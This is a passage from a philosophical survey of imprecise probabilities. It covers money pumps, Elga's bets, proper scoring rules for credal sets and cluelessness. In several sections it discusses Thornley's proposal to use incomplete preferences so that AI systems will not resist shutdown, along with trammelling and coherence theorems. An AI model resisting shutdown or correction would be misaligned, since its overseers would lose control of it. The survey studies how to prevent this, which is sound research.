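| Second only | 15 | −10 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bet has a negative expected value under some distributions, so an agent that uses maximality or E-admissibility and considers the bets one at a time may refuse both. It then gets nothing, although taking both would have guaranteed it 5. A precise agent never refuses both, because the first bet is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and the second if p is above 0.4.

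Elga accepts that an agent may reasonably take only one of the bets, but thinks it cannot reasonably refuse both. He argues that no acceptable decision rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both, and concludes that rational agents have precise probabilities. An agent could use the midpoint of its range for each event, which here would mean using p = 0.5 and taking both bets. But in errata published in 2012, Elga calls this rule even worse than he had first claimed. One problem is that the midpoints may not add up to 1. In Walley's football example, they are 5/12 for a win, 3/8 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, which add up to 23/24. An agent that treated these as fair prices would sell all three bets for 23/24 and then have to pay out 1.

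A maximin agent that considers each of Elga's bets alone refuses both, because each has a lower expectation of −2.5. A maximin agent that looks ahead takes both. If it takes the first bet, it will also take the second, which raises its lower expectation from −2.5 to 5. If it refuses the first, it will refuse the second too and get 0. Elga's bets therefore do not exploit an agent that looks ahead, though in other cases it would still pay to avoid free evidence.

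Several philosophers deny that Elga has ruled out every acceptable rule. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes a rule that gives the right result for the two bets, but then constructs a more elaborate series of choices that is harder for imprecise agents to handle. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that imprecise agents can make reasonable sequences of choices without them. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, distinguishes Elga's claim that rational agents avoid a certain kind of sequence from his claim that only precise agents can be relied on to avoid it.

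The first of these claims needs some conditions. An agent with a precise p of 0.65 may refuse the first bet, learn that the coin favours tails, lower p to 0.35, and then refuse the second without having made a mistake. But if the agent's beliefs stay the same, Elga seems right that refusing both bets is a mistake.

An imprecise agent can avoid this mistake by comparing whole plans. At every p, refusing both bets is worse than taking both, so maximality rules out refusing both and permits the other three plans. But an agent that has refused the first bet must then take the second, even though it could have refused the second if that were the only bet offered. Its choice depends on a bet that no longer affects what it can win, which conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability. Elga's problem therefore depends on the same assumption as the money pump for completeness.

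### Keeping track of rejected options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy that breaks with this assumption. He wants to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down. Under his policy, an agent never chooses an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded A for B therefore refuses A − 1. In the longer pump, the agent can refuse all four offers and keep A, because it knows that after refusing B it will not take B − 1.

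Thornley gives a more general version, the Caprice Rule, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell. An agent following this rule rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result at least as good by all of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has passed up A to choose between B and C. The policy could require it to act against a preference only by ruling out B, because B is worse than A, and leaving C, which is worse than B. But then C is also worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

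The same holds for longer series. If strict preference is transitive and there are finitely many possible outcomes, at least one of them is not worse than any other. An agent that aims for such an outcome never gives up a better one and never has to choose an option it likes less than an available alternative.

Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, the Conservative Approach, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this policy would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he does not see why it should. The agent's only reason for not planning to take B − 1 was that it could have B instead, and this reason disappears once B is no longer available.

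Gustafsson seems right that an agent that takes B − 1 at the fourth offer makes no mistake there. But an agent can follow the policy without thinking that rationality requires it, and Gustafsson says the policy conflicts with separability only if we treat it as a requirement. An agent that reliably refuses B − 1 is choosing an option he considers permissible, and it never pays for something it could have kept. He still holds that such an agent should not trade A for B in the first place, even if it is certain to keep B. This is hard to accept, because the agent does not prefer A to B.

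Another proposal is to settle such choices by a vote among complete rankings of the options. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) applies this to a similar pump by Peterson, in which an agent gives up A, trades its way to a worse version, A − 1, and then pays to get A back. The agent can't compare B with A or A − 1, so B can rank above, between or below them. A comes top in two of these three rankings and B in one, so the agent keeps A and never starts trading. But if we add B − 1 as an option, there are six possible rankings, and A and B each come top in three. It seems odd that adding a worse version of B should affect whether the agent should choose A over B.

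### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a formal rule similar to Thornley's policy and proves what it can achieve. He starts from strong maximality, a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Under this rule, the agent first eliminates every option that it strictly prefers another option to. It then eliminates any option it considers exactly as good as one already eliminated, and repeats this step until it can eliminate nothing more. The second step matters only for agents whose preferences, unlike unanimity preferences, are not fully transitive. Petersen allows for such agents, and requires only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

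Dynamic Strong Maximality extends this rule to series of choices. At each point, the agent finds the plans that are strongly maximal among those still open to it. If there are several, it discards any that is strictly worse than a plan it could have followed earlier and may follow any of the rest. After the agent has traded A for B, both B and A − 1 are strongly maximal, but A − 1 is worse than A, which the agent could have kept, so it keeps B.

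Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a certain loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain. If there are no chance events, even a short-sighted agent that uses strong maximality is unexploitable, because a pump that forced it to lose would need a cycle containing a strict preference. An agent that looks ahead and uses Dynamic Strong Maximality is also opportunistic. It can reach exactly the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, which are A and B in the pump with four offers.

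When there are chance events, the agent remains opportunistic as long as their probabilities do not depend on what it plans to do afterwards. An agent that works backwards from its later choices does not need this restriction. Petersen shows that working backwards with strong maximality alone is not enough, so the condition about earlier plans is also needed.

Petersen assumes in the results about chance events that the agent has precise probabilities, so all its indecision comes from its tastes. The results without chance events apply to trades between A and B if nobody reveals anything about the coin until trading ends, because we can treat each gamble as a fixed outcome. But the proofs do not cover cases like White's painted coin, where an agent with a credal set learns something between choices and its probabilities dilate.

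### Do past choices remove the agent's indecision?

An agent that takes its past choices into account might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. If the agent trades A for B and then gets an unexpected offer of A − 1, it has to keep B. It then looks to an observer as if the agent prefers B to A − 1.

Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows what choices it will face, because its behaviour after picking a plan does not show that the alternatives were unacceptable. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot decide between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked its direction arbitrarily.

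He gives an example with two successive choices, which we can adapt to the coin. The agent first chooses between A and B + 1, then between A + 1 and B, and keeps both gambles it chooses.

| First choice | Second choice | Total expected value | Range across the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A + 1 | 20p + 1 | 7 to 15 |
| B + 1 | B | 21 − 20p | 7 to 15 |
| B + 1 | A + 1 | 12 | 12 |
| A | B | 10 | 10 |

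The last plan is worse than the third at every p, but the agent may follow any of the other three. No precise agent would find all three acceptable, because it would have to be indifferent in both choices, and that requires p to be 0.55 in the first and 0.45 in the second. So the agent's preferences remain incomplete. But for each of these three plans, there is a precise agent that would follow it. A precise agent chooses A and A + 1 if p is above 0.55, B + 1 and B if p is below 0.45, and B + 1 and A + 1 if p is in between.

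The pattern continues in longer series. Suppose the agent knows that it will choose many times between A and B plus a bonus of varying size. If it took B with a small bonus but passed up B with a larger one, it could do better for certain by reversing those two choices. So under any plan it may follow, the agent takes A when the bonus is below some cutoff and B when the bonus is above it, just as a precise agent would. The agent's indecision affects only where it sets the cutoff.

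This supports Wentworth's objection in the comments on Petersen's essay. He thinks Dynamic Strong Maximality moves all the trammelling to the start, since the agent picks a plan and then behaves as though it had complete preferences. He cares about this later behaviour when it comes to shutting down AI systems. Petersen replies that what the agent was willing to choose at the start matters too, because it shows whether the agent minds shifting probability from one outcome to another. An agent that doesn't mind has no reason to use resources to influence which one happens. Both points seem right, because the agent has no preference about which cutoff it ends up with, but once it has settled on one, it chooses as consistently as a precise agent.

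Petersen accepts that trammelling can occur when the agent discovers choices it had not considered. Its past decisions may restrict it further if these choices involve new outcomes, as when it gets the unexpected offer of A − 1, but not otherwise. But he proves that the agent can always choose freely between options if it cannot compare them with each other and no other option is better than any of them.

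He also gives a minimum number of unbeaten options. If we can sort all options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes, each class has at least one unbeaten option. We cannot sort the options in the coin example this way, because the agent can compare A with A + 5, and A + 5 with B, but not A with B. The minimum therefore does not apply to this agent, although the result about unbeaten options does.

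### Contracts between subagents

Wentworth and Lorell give another reason to expect complete preferences. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents that each have complete preferences and can veto any trade. For an agent with a credal set, we can think of each distribution in the set as a subagent.

In one example, John and David have to share a pizza. John values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3, while David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. Someone then offers them anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy.

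| Trades they accept | Possible results | Expected value for John | Expected value for David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Mushroom or anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Both | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mushroom for anchovy only | Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Anchovy for pepperoni only | Mushroom or pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

John vetoes the trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would do better if they agreed beforehand to give up these vetoes. If they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, they would get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. If the starting chances are unequal, they can randomise. For example, if they start with anchovy two-thirds of the time, John can always give up his veto and David can give up his with probability one half, which keeps the chance of ending up with anchovy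 at two-thirds.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this can help whenever an agent prefers one option to another but is undecided between each of them and a third. The small-improvement test is used to find this pattern. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to commit itself to complete preferences, and so to become a utility maximiser.

They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and point out several problems. The subagents ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the contract. This would make sense if a designer or a training process chose the preferences of a short-sighted agent. The subagents must also agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find a contract that suits them all. Distributions that differ only about the coin meet this condition, but a credal set may include distributions that also differ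 about future offers.

Thornley objects that the loss comes from letting subagents veto one trade at a time. An agent that compares whole plans under the Caprice Rule needs no contract. It won't refuse both trades, since accepting both is better for John and for David, but it may follow any of the other three plans. The table has the same structure as Elga's bets, where the agent must not refuse both but may do anything else. Each of the three permitted plans also maximises some weighted average of the two utilities. Accepting both trades is best if John's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, one of the other two plans is best if it is lower, and the other is best if it is higher. So Wentworth and Lorell are right that the agent will act like some utility maximiser here, but it doesn't have to complete its preferences to avoid the loss.

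Wentworth replies that the Caprice Rule requires the agent to know which trades will be available, and that small decision trees are poor models of the real world. Thornley answers that an uncertain agent can treat an early choice as a lottery over what it would later get. An agent unaware that a better option will come up may miss it, but has no reason to change its preferences, because it does not know what it missed.

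Thornley argues that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences doesn't always help, even when the designer can foresee the offers. Suppose choosing A forfeits an improved version of A in half of cases, and choosing B forfeits an improved version of B in the other half. An agent that chooses A with probability q then misses an improvement with probability 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5, whatever q is. Giving it a preference for A or B would help only if one kind of case were more common than the other.

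### What coherence theorems prove

People who write about AI safety often cite coherence theorems, which are supposed to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or lose something it values. Thornley argues that there are no such theorems. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about losses. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences between outcomes. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that, under certain conditions, a strategy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution. But it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

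Petersen's results are theorems about agents that follow his rule. They disprove the claim that incomplete preferences always expose an agent to dominated outcomes, but they do not show that any actual agent will follow the rule.

Gustafsson's conclusion, by contrast, rests on assumptions about rational choice, above all separability. Several of his other arguments, including those for transitivity, continuity and the standard form of independence, depend on completeness, so they fail if his argument for completeness fails. His arguments against cycles of strict preference and against Ellsberg's choices don't need completeness, but they also use separability.

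Even if Gustafsson is right, it doesn't follow that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely, and he does not claim that avoiding such preferences is useful. To predict what preferences AI systems will have, we would also need to know whether they will face such situations and how training will change them if they do. Training might give a system complete preferences, or teach it to keep track of what it has turned down. Thornley admits that training may be an obstacle to his proposal, and that an agent may be indifferent to completing its own preferences. Such an agent would have no reason to complete them or to resist if something else did.

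## Can a set of probabilities be accurate, and where do its limits come from?

In money-pump arguments, we judge an agent by what it might lose in trade. We can also judge beliefs by how close they are to the truth, and there is a standard way to measure this for a single probability. Several theorems show that no measure with the same properties exists for sets of probabilities. Some philosophers conclude that a rational agent should not have imprecise beliefs.

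### Scoring a single probability

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability r that a coin will land heads. The squared-error score, also called the Brier score, imposes a penalty of (1 − r)² if the coin lands heads and r² if it lands tails. If the forecaster believes that heads has probability p, its expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Only the second term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r = p. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.22 if it reports 0.6, and 0.25 if it reports 0.9. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster always expects to do better by reporting what it believes than by reporting anything else.

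Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain that de Finetti came to prefer scores to bets because a bookmaker may have a reason to misstate its prices. If its fair price for a bet is 0.50 but it thinks the customer's is 0.75, it will announce 0.70. Scores also expose incoherent beliefs. Someone who reports 0.6 for heads and 0.7 for tails gets a total penalty of 0.65 if the coin lands heads and 0.45 if it lands tails. Reports of 0.45 and 0.55 would have reduced the penalties to 0.605 and 0.405. De Finetti proved that a set of forecasts would lead to a sure loss as betting prices exactly when some rival set has a lower penalty in every state.

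Joyce uses scores without any betting or payment. He treats the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy and argues that all rules about what to believe come from the aim of being accurate.

### Why numerical scores fail for ranges

Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a natural way to extend the squared-error score to a range. If the event happens, we score the upper probability, and if it doesn't, we score the lower one. But then the range from 0 to 1 never gets a penalty, so we also have to penalise width. If we simply add the width, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 gets 0.09 + 0.4 = 0.49 whether or not the event happens, while a report of exactly 0.5 gets 0.25. An agent with that range should therefore report 0.5.

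If we make the penalty for width smaller by multiplying the width by 0.3 before adding it, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 gets a total penalty of 0.21 and beats 0.5. But it also beats every other range centred on 0.5, so an agent whose real range is 0.4 to 0.6 should report 0.3 to 0.7 too. Each of these ranges gets the same penalty on heads as on tails, so the agent's beliefs about the coin can't affect which one it prefers to report.

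Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that a continuous score cannot be strictly proper for probability ranges if it gives each report a single number. They assume that an agent may always choose one report over another if the first does at least as well however the coin lands. Later papers usually cite the 2012 version of this result.

In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) gives a simple proof of a similar result. She measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that the accuracy of a precise belief changes continuously with the probability. For any range, some precise probability is therefore exactly as accurate if the coin lands heads. If either were more accurate than the other on tails, it would sometimes do better and never do worse. Schoenfield assumes that no coherent belief, precise or imprecise, can lose to another in this way, so the two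 must also be equally accurate on tails.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the theorem by Seidenfeld and colleagues. If ranges can be rational beliefs, the following assumptions cannot all hold:

- **Extensionality:** inaccuracy depends only on the belief and on whether the proposition is true.
- **Continuity:** similar beliefs are similarly inaccurate.
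- **Quantifiability:** inaccuracy is a single non-negative number.
- **Admissibility:** if a belief is rational from the agent's point of view, so is any belief that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
- **Strict immodesty:** a rational agent considers only its own beliefs rational.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a stronger result for agents that use unanimity preference. If such agents must always expect an honest report to do at least as well as any other under every distribution in their set, the score must be the same for all reports, which makes it useless. For example, an agent with the range 0.4 to 0.6 must expect its own range to do at least as well as 0.3 to 0.7 at every p from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent with the range 0.3 to 0.7 must expect its own range to do at least as well as 0.4 to 0.6 at those same values. The two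 reports therefore have equal expected scores there. Because an expected score is a straight line in p, the two reports must get the same score however the coin lands.

### The argument against imprecise beliefs

Schoenfield uses her result to argue against Joyce's view that evidence sometimes requires imprecise beliefs. If some precise belief is never less accurate than a range, then someone who bases all rules of belief on accuracy has no grounds for requiring the range.

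The problem remains even without numerical scores in a case like our coin, whose range is centred on 0.5. Schoenfield assumes that accuracy depends only on how confident the agent is in each proposition and which propositions are true. An agent whose range for heads is 0.3 to 0.7 has the same range for tails, so it is equally accurate however the coin lands. The same is true of an agent that assigns 0.5 to each. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 for one outcome, it would be more accurate for both, which Schoenfield has already ruled out.

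The same reasoning shows that the range is never less accurate than 0.5. So accuracy could not require even an agent that knows the coin is fair to believe 0.5. This conflicts with the Principal Principle, which requires an agent to match its beliefs to the chances it knows. Schoenfield concludes that people who base rationality on accuracy and accept this principle should not even permit ranges. Rejecting ranges altogether avoids the conflict, because they no longer have to assume that a range cannot be less accurate than 0.5 in every case.

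A related problem is that standard accuracy-based approaches allow an agent to switch between precise and imprecise beliefs without new evidence, as Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield point out in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. They develop a different approach, which allows an agent to arbitrarily make its beliefs precise but not imprecise.

Schoenfield's argument is a serious problem for Joyce, who thinks that rules of evidence matter only as means to accuracy. It is less of a problem for people who think that agents should respect their evidence for its own sake, or who, like Walley, start from betting. They can accept her result and conclude that rationality requires more than pursuing accuracy.

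### Replies that change the score

Joyce responds to the theorem by dropping the assumption that inaccuracy is a single number, whereas Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler drop strict immodesty. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.901, strict immodesty requires each to consider the other irrational, even though each expects the other's squared error to be only a millionth greater than their own. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think it is enough that a rational agent does not consider its own beliefs irrational. This seems reasonable as a standard of belief, but it may leave an agent with no incentive to report its range honestly, because other reports can score just as well.

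Seidenfeld and colleagues show that two separate scores can give an agent an incentive to report its lower and upper limits truthfully. The first score applies only to the reported lower limit r, with a penalty of (1 − r)² on heads and 1 + r² on tails. The extra 1 makes tails the worse outcome, so a maximin agent whose probability of heads, p, ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 evaluates its report at p = 0.3. Its expected penalty is then 1 − 0.6r + r², which is smallest at r = 0.3. The second score puts the extra 1 on heads and similarly leads the agent to report 0.7 as its upper limit.

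If we added the two scores, the honest range would get 1.58 and a report of 0.5 would get 1.5, however the coin landed. So Seidenfeld and colleagues use the second score only to break ties on the first. Honest reporting is then strictly best for a maximin agent, and for one that applies E-admissibility before maximin. But it would be hard to pay a forecaster this way, because the smallest difference in the first score would have to outweigh any difference in the second.

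Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, scores the list of gambles an agent judges desirable. The score averages penalties for two kinds of error, roughly judging a gamble desirable when it isn't and failing to judge it desirable when it is. Konek aims to show that every coherent list is admissible under some score of this kind. This is a weaker demand than strict propriety, which requires one score to work for every agent.

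An agent with a wide range of probabilities judges few gambles desirable, so it rarely endorses a bad gamble but often fails to endorse a good one. How well its range scores presumably depends on how the accuracy measure weighs these two errors. More generally, *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* argues that only some accuracy measures, paired with only some decision rules, recommend imprecision. People who defend imprecise beliefs on grounds of accuracy therefore need an independent reason to adopt one of those measures.

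### Scores for forecasts that people use

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) think that earlier attempts to score imprecise forecasts failed because they ignored what a forecast is for and where the data come from. In their approach, a user applies the maximin rule to the forecast, and the forecast's penalty is the user's resulting loss. The data may come from several distributions, as when each toss uses a coin with a different bias. The forecaster tries to do well under the worst of these distributions.

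A single probability can be enough if the forecaster knows the user's losses. Suppose a set of coins has chances of heads from 0.3 to 0.7 and the loss is squared error. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25 for every coin, and any other single forecast does worse at one end of the range. But Fröhlich and Williamson show that the forecaster may need a range if the losses are unknown. Suppose the chance of rain varies from 20% to 30%. One user carries an umbrella if the chance could be as high as 28%, and another waters a garden if it could be as low as 22%. Both should act, but no single probability would lead both to do so. This is a good practical reason to report ranges when chances really vary, but it doesn't show that an agent who knows little about one coin should have imprecise beliefs.

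In Singh and colleagues' scheme, the user tells the forecaster how they will turn the reported range into a decision, and pays the forecaster a share of the result. If the forecaster knows the exact rule, it may have no reason to report the whole range. For example, if the user always takes the midpoint, reports of 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.7 lead to the same decision. So the user picks a rule at random after receiving the report, for instance by drawing a weight λ between 0 and 1 and using λ times the lower limit plus (1 − λ) times the upper limit. Singh and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then strictly best, provided the forecaster applies the same weight to its own range when it evaluates each possible draw.

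The method works only with forecasters who are willing to resolve their indecision the way the user does. Suppose instead that the forecaster considers each p in its range separately, the user's loss is squared error, and all weights are equally likely. The random weight makes the user's number vary, so at every p, reporting 0.3 to 0.7 has an expected penalty about 0.013 higher than reporting 0.5.

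We can also judge forecasts by their calibration. If a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 tosses, the number of heads should match the sum of these probabilities, which is 50. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends this to ranges by requiring the number of events to lie between the sums of the lower and upper probabilities. A forecaster who gives heads a range of 0.3 to 0.7 on each toss then passes if 30 to 70 tosses land heads. But a forecaster who always reports 0 to 1 passes whatever happens, so we also need to reward narrower forecasts. Fröhlich and Williamson use a different definition of calibration. They find that the imprecise forecast with the best score need not be calibrated, although the goals of scoring best and being calibrated agree when forecasts are precise.

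### Are exact limits as arbitrary as exact probabilities?

Someone who gives rain a probability of 80% will find it hard to explain why they didn't choose 81%. A common remedy is to give a range, such as 70% to 90%. But *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) points out that our beliefs often don't have exact limits either. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) argues that imprecise beliefs face the same worry about arbitrariness that was supposed to motivate them.

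Sometimes the evidence sets the limits, as it does for the unknown colours in Ellsberg's urn. But nothing similar sets the limits on the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The exact limits also affect what an agent chooses. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, the agent prefers A (the bet on heads) to B (the bet on tails) once the bonus on A is above 4. If the lower limit were 0.31, a bonus of more than 3.8 would be enough. An agent with no reason to choose 0.3 over 0.31 as the lower limit therefore has no reason to place the threshold at 4 rather than 3.8.

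Walley thinks most models describe an agent only in part, so he can reply that we may set the limits wide on purpose without misdescribing the agent. But if the set leaves out some of the agent's preferences, we can no longer infer that the agent is undecided between A and B just because distributions in the set rank them differently. The reply therefore suits someone modelling an agent better than someone who wants to know what the agent should believe.

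Lyon thinks the limits are vague. He compares beliefs to clouds, which have no exact boundaries, and regards credal sets as imperfect models of beliefs because they are precise. He also develops a model that uses fuzzy sets, in which membership comes in degrees, so a probability of 0.31 might belong to the set less fully than 0.5. If someone asks why 0.31 belongs to degree 0.6 and not 0.61, Lyon can answer that these degrees are part of the model and not of the belief.

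A defender of precise probabilities can say the same about 0.5. Lyon is sympathetic to using both models and presents evidence that combining them can make a group's pooled estimates more accurate. But a set represents indecision better than a single probability does. If an agent's range is from about 0.3 to about 0.7, the set is wrong only about bonuses close to 4. A single probability of 0.5 implies that any bonus, however small, makes the agent prefer A, which is wrong for nearly all bonuses below 4. Vagueness therefore seems to be the best answer for an agent that really is undecided.

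### Averaging over candidate probabilities

Carr thinks that the arbitrariness comes from an idealisation in the imprecise view. She argues that removing it effectively leaves us with a precise view, on which the agent is uncertain about what to believe. We can represent this uncertainty with a second-order distribution, which gives each candidate probability p a weight w(p). If the weights add up to 1, the expected value of a gamble f is

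Σ w(p) E_p(f) = E_q(f), where q = Σ w(p) p.

The agent therefore evaluates every bet on a single toss as if its probability for heads were exactly q. The table shows the result for different weights.

| Weights on the candidate values of p | Average | A minus B | A + 1 minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half on 0.3 and half on 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Three quarters on 0.3 and a quarter on 0.7 | 0.4 | −2 | −1 |
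| No weights (credal set) | None | −4 to 4 | −3 to 5 |

The agents in the first two rows are indifferent between A and B, and a bonus of 1 makes them prefer A. The agent in the third row prefers B in both comparisons. Only the agent with the credal set is undecided. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013), which describes a medical expert system, cites a similar result by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen. They showed that if the probabilities in a network are themselves uncertain, a program should use only their mean values to process a case.

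The weights still matter when the agent learns. After one head, the agent in the first row moves to about 0.53 and the agent in the second row to 0.58. Joyce complains, in a passage Schoenfield quotes, that someone who believes 0.5 is "acting as if he has some reason to rule out" other chances. The weights help to answer this complaint, because an agent that spreads its weight evenly does not rule out any chance from 0.3 to 0.7. But that agent needs an exact weight for every candidate, and if its evidence could not justify two exact limits, it is hard to see how it could justify all these weights.

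An agent could instead use a set of second-order distributions, whose averages would again form a range. If this range ran from 0.45 to 0.55, the agent would remain undecided between A and B until the bonus on A exceeded 1, and we could still ask why the range should start at 0.45.

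## Does imprecision leave us without guidance on choices with far-reaching effects?

The wider an agent's credal set, the fewer options maximality rules out. Some philosophers think our evidence about the distant future is too weak to support a narrow set. If they are right, someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, including people who will live thousands of years from now, may find nearly every choice permissible. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness.

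### Simple and complex cluelessness

James Lenman argued in 2000 that we cannot tell which of our actions have the best consequences, because most of those consequences lie in a future we cannot foresee. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady cross the road. The delay changes when other people get home, and so which children some of them conceive, and everything those children do has further effects. Greaves agrees with Lenman that these effects almost certainly outweigh the help itself and are unlikely to cancel out. If each of 10,000 independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total's average distance from zero is about 80, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

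But Greaves thinks this is no problem for someone who chooses by expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value. This reasoning needs a principle that treats possibilities as equally likely when the evidence favours neither. Greaves accepts that an unrestricted version of the principle contradicts itself, but she thinks a restricted version must be true, because medical statistics and everyday reasoning rely on one.

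She worries more about cases of what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have some reasons to expect one action's long-term effects to be much better than another's, some reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Unlike the stories about the old lady, these arguments don't come in matching pairs, so we cannot assume that they cancel.

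### Nets or wishes

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, compares this charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. A wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the nets save a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that an impartial agent is still not required to prefer the nets. Even a tiny change in the chance of human extinction could matter more than the direct benefits, and we don't know which donation would raise or lower that chance. He concludes that the agent's credal set should include at least one distribution that favours the wish, in which case maximality permits both donations.

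Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put numbers on the case. Future generations get −100 if the world depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't. The probability of depletion is 0.3 if the agent pays for a wish. If it pays for nets, we can let the probability be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 0.3, but then the nets are never better for future generations under any distribution, so the agent would not be clueless about them.)

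| Donation | Child with malaria | Child with a wish | Future generations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 20 | −60 to 30 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The nets are better only if the probability of depletion after buying them is below 0.36. The maximin rule chooses the wish.

E-admissibility agrees with maximality when there are only two options, but Mogensen points out that it could rule out the wish when there are more. If nets are harmful because they increase the population, paying for family planning should do even more good than granting a wish. If some such alternative beats the wish under every distribution where the wish beats the nets, the wish is never best. But he doubts we can find such alternatives, because family planning programmes have uncertain side effects too.

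### A pause in AI development

During the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an online event about a series of essays by Anthony DiGiovanni, one critic discussed an agent that must decide whether to support a pause in AI development. The agent's probability p that a pause would lower existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) runs from 0.45 to 0.65. If we score a pause that lowers the risk as 1 and one that backfires as −1, supporting the pause is worth 2p − 1 and opposing it is worth 1 − 2p.

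| Option | Value at p = 0.45 | Value at p = 0.65 | Largest shortfall from the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the pause | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Oppose the pause | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Maximality permits all three options, since none is better than another across the whole range. Maximin picks doing nothing.

The critic complains that maximality depends only on whether at least one distribution favours each side, and so ignores that the range leans towards support. Maximality would give the same answer if the range ran from 0.01 to 0.99. Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* also seeks guidance where maximality gives none, but one reader doubted that a credal set contains any usable information beyond what all its members agree on.

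That doubt is reasonable if the information is that p is probably above 0.5, because the set assigns no weights to its members. But the sizes of the possible gains and losses are information too. An agent supports the pause if it minimises its largest shortfall, or if it uses Hurwicz's rule with a weight above 0.25 on the upper expectation. The critic therefore has a fair point against maximality, but not against credal sets.

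A participant in the discussion *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* argues that a forecaster who says "10% to 40%" should have combined the analysis into one number, such as 30%. The reply was that this is an objection to imprecise beliefs themselves, whatever decision rule we use with them.

### The case against a best guess

Greaves considers a sceptic who thinks that each agent should settle on precise probabilities and maximise expected value. She allows that the sceptic may be right. Mogensen calls the sceptic's view the Naive Response, because he thinks it understates how little we know. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, favours precise probabilities.

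DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that our problem is worse than uncertainty about known possibilities. To calculate an expected value, we need a list of possible outcomes, but our actions could have many outcomes we have never thought of. He replaces expected value with a version that allows for this unawareness, and argues that we cannot use this version to compare strategies.

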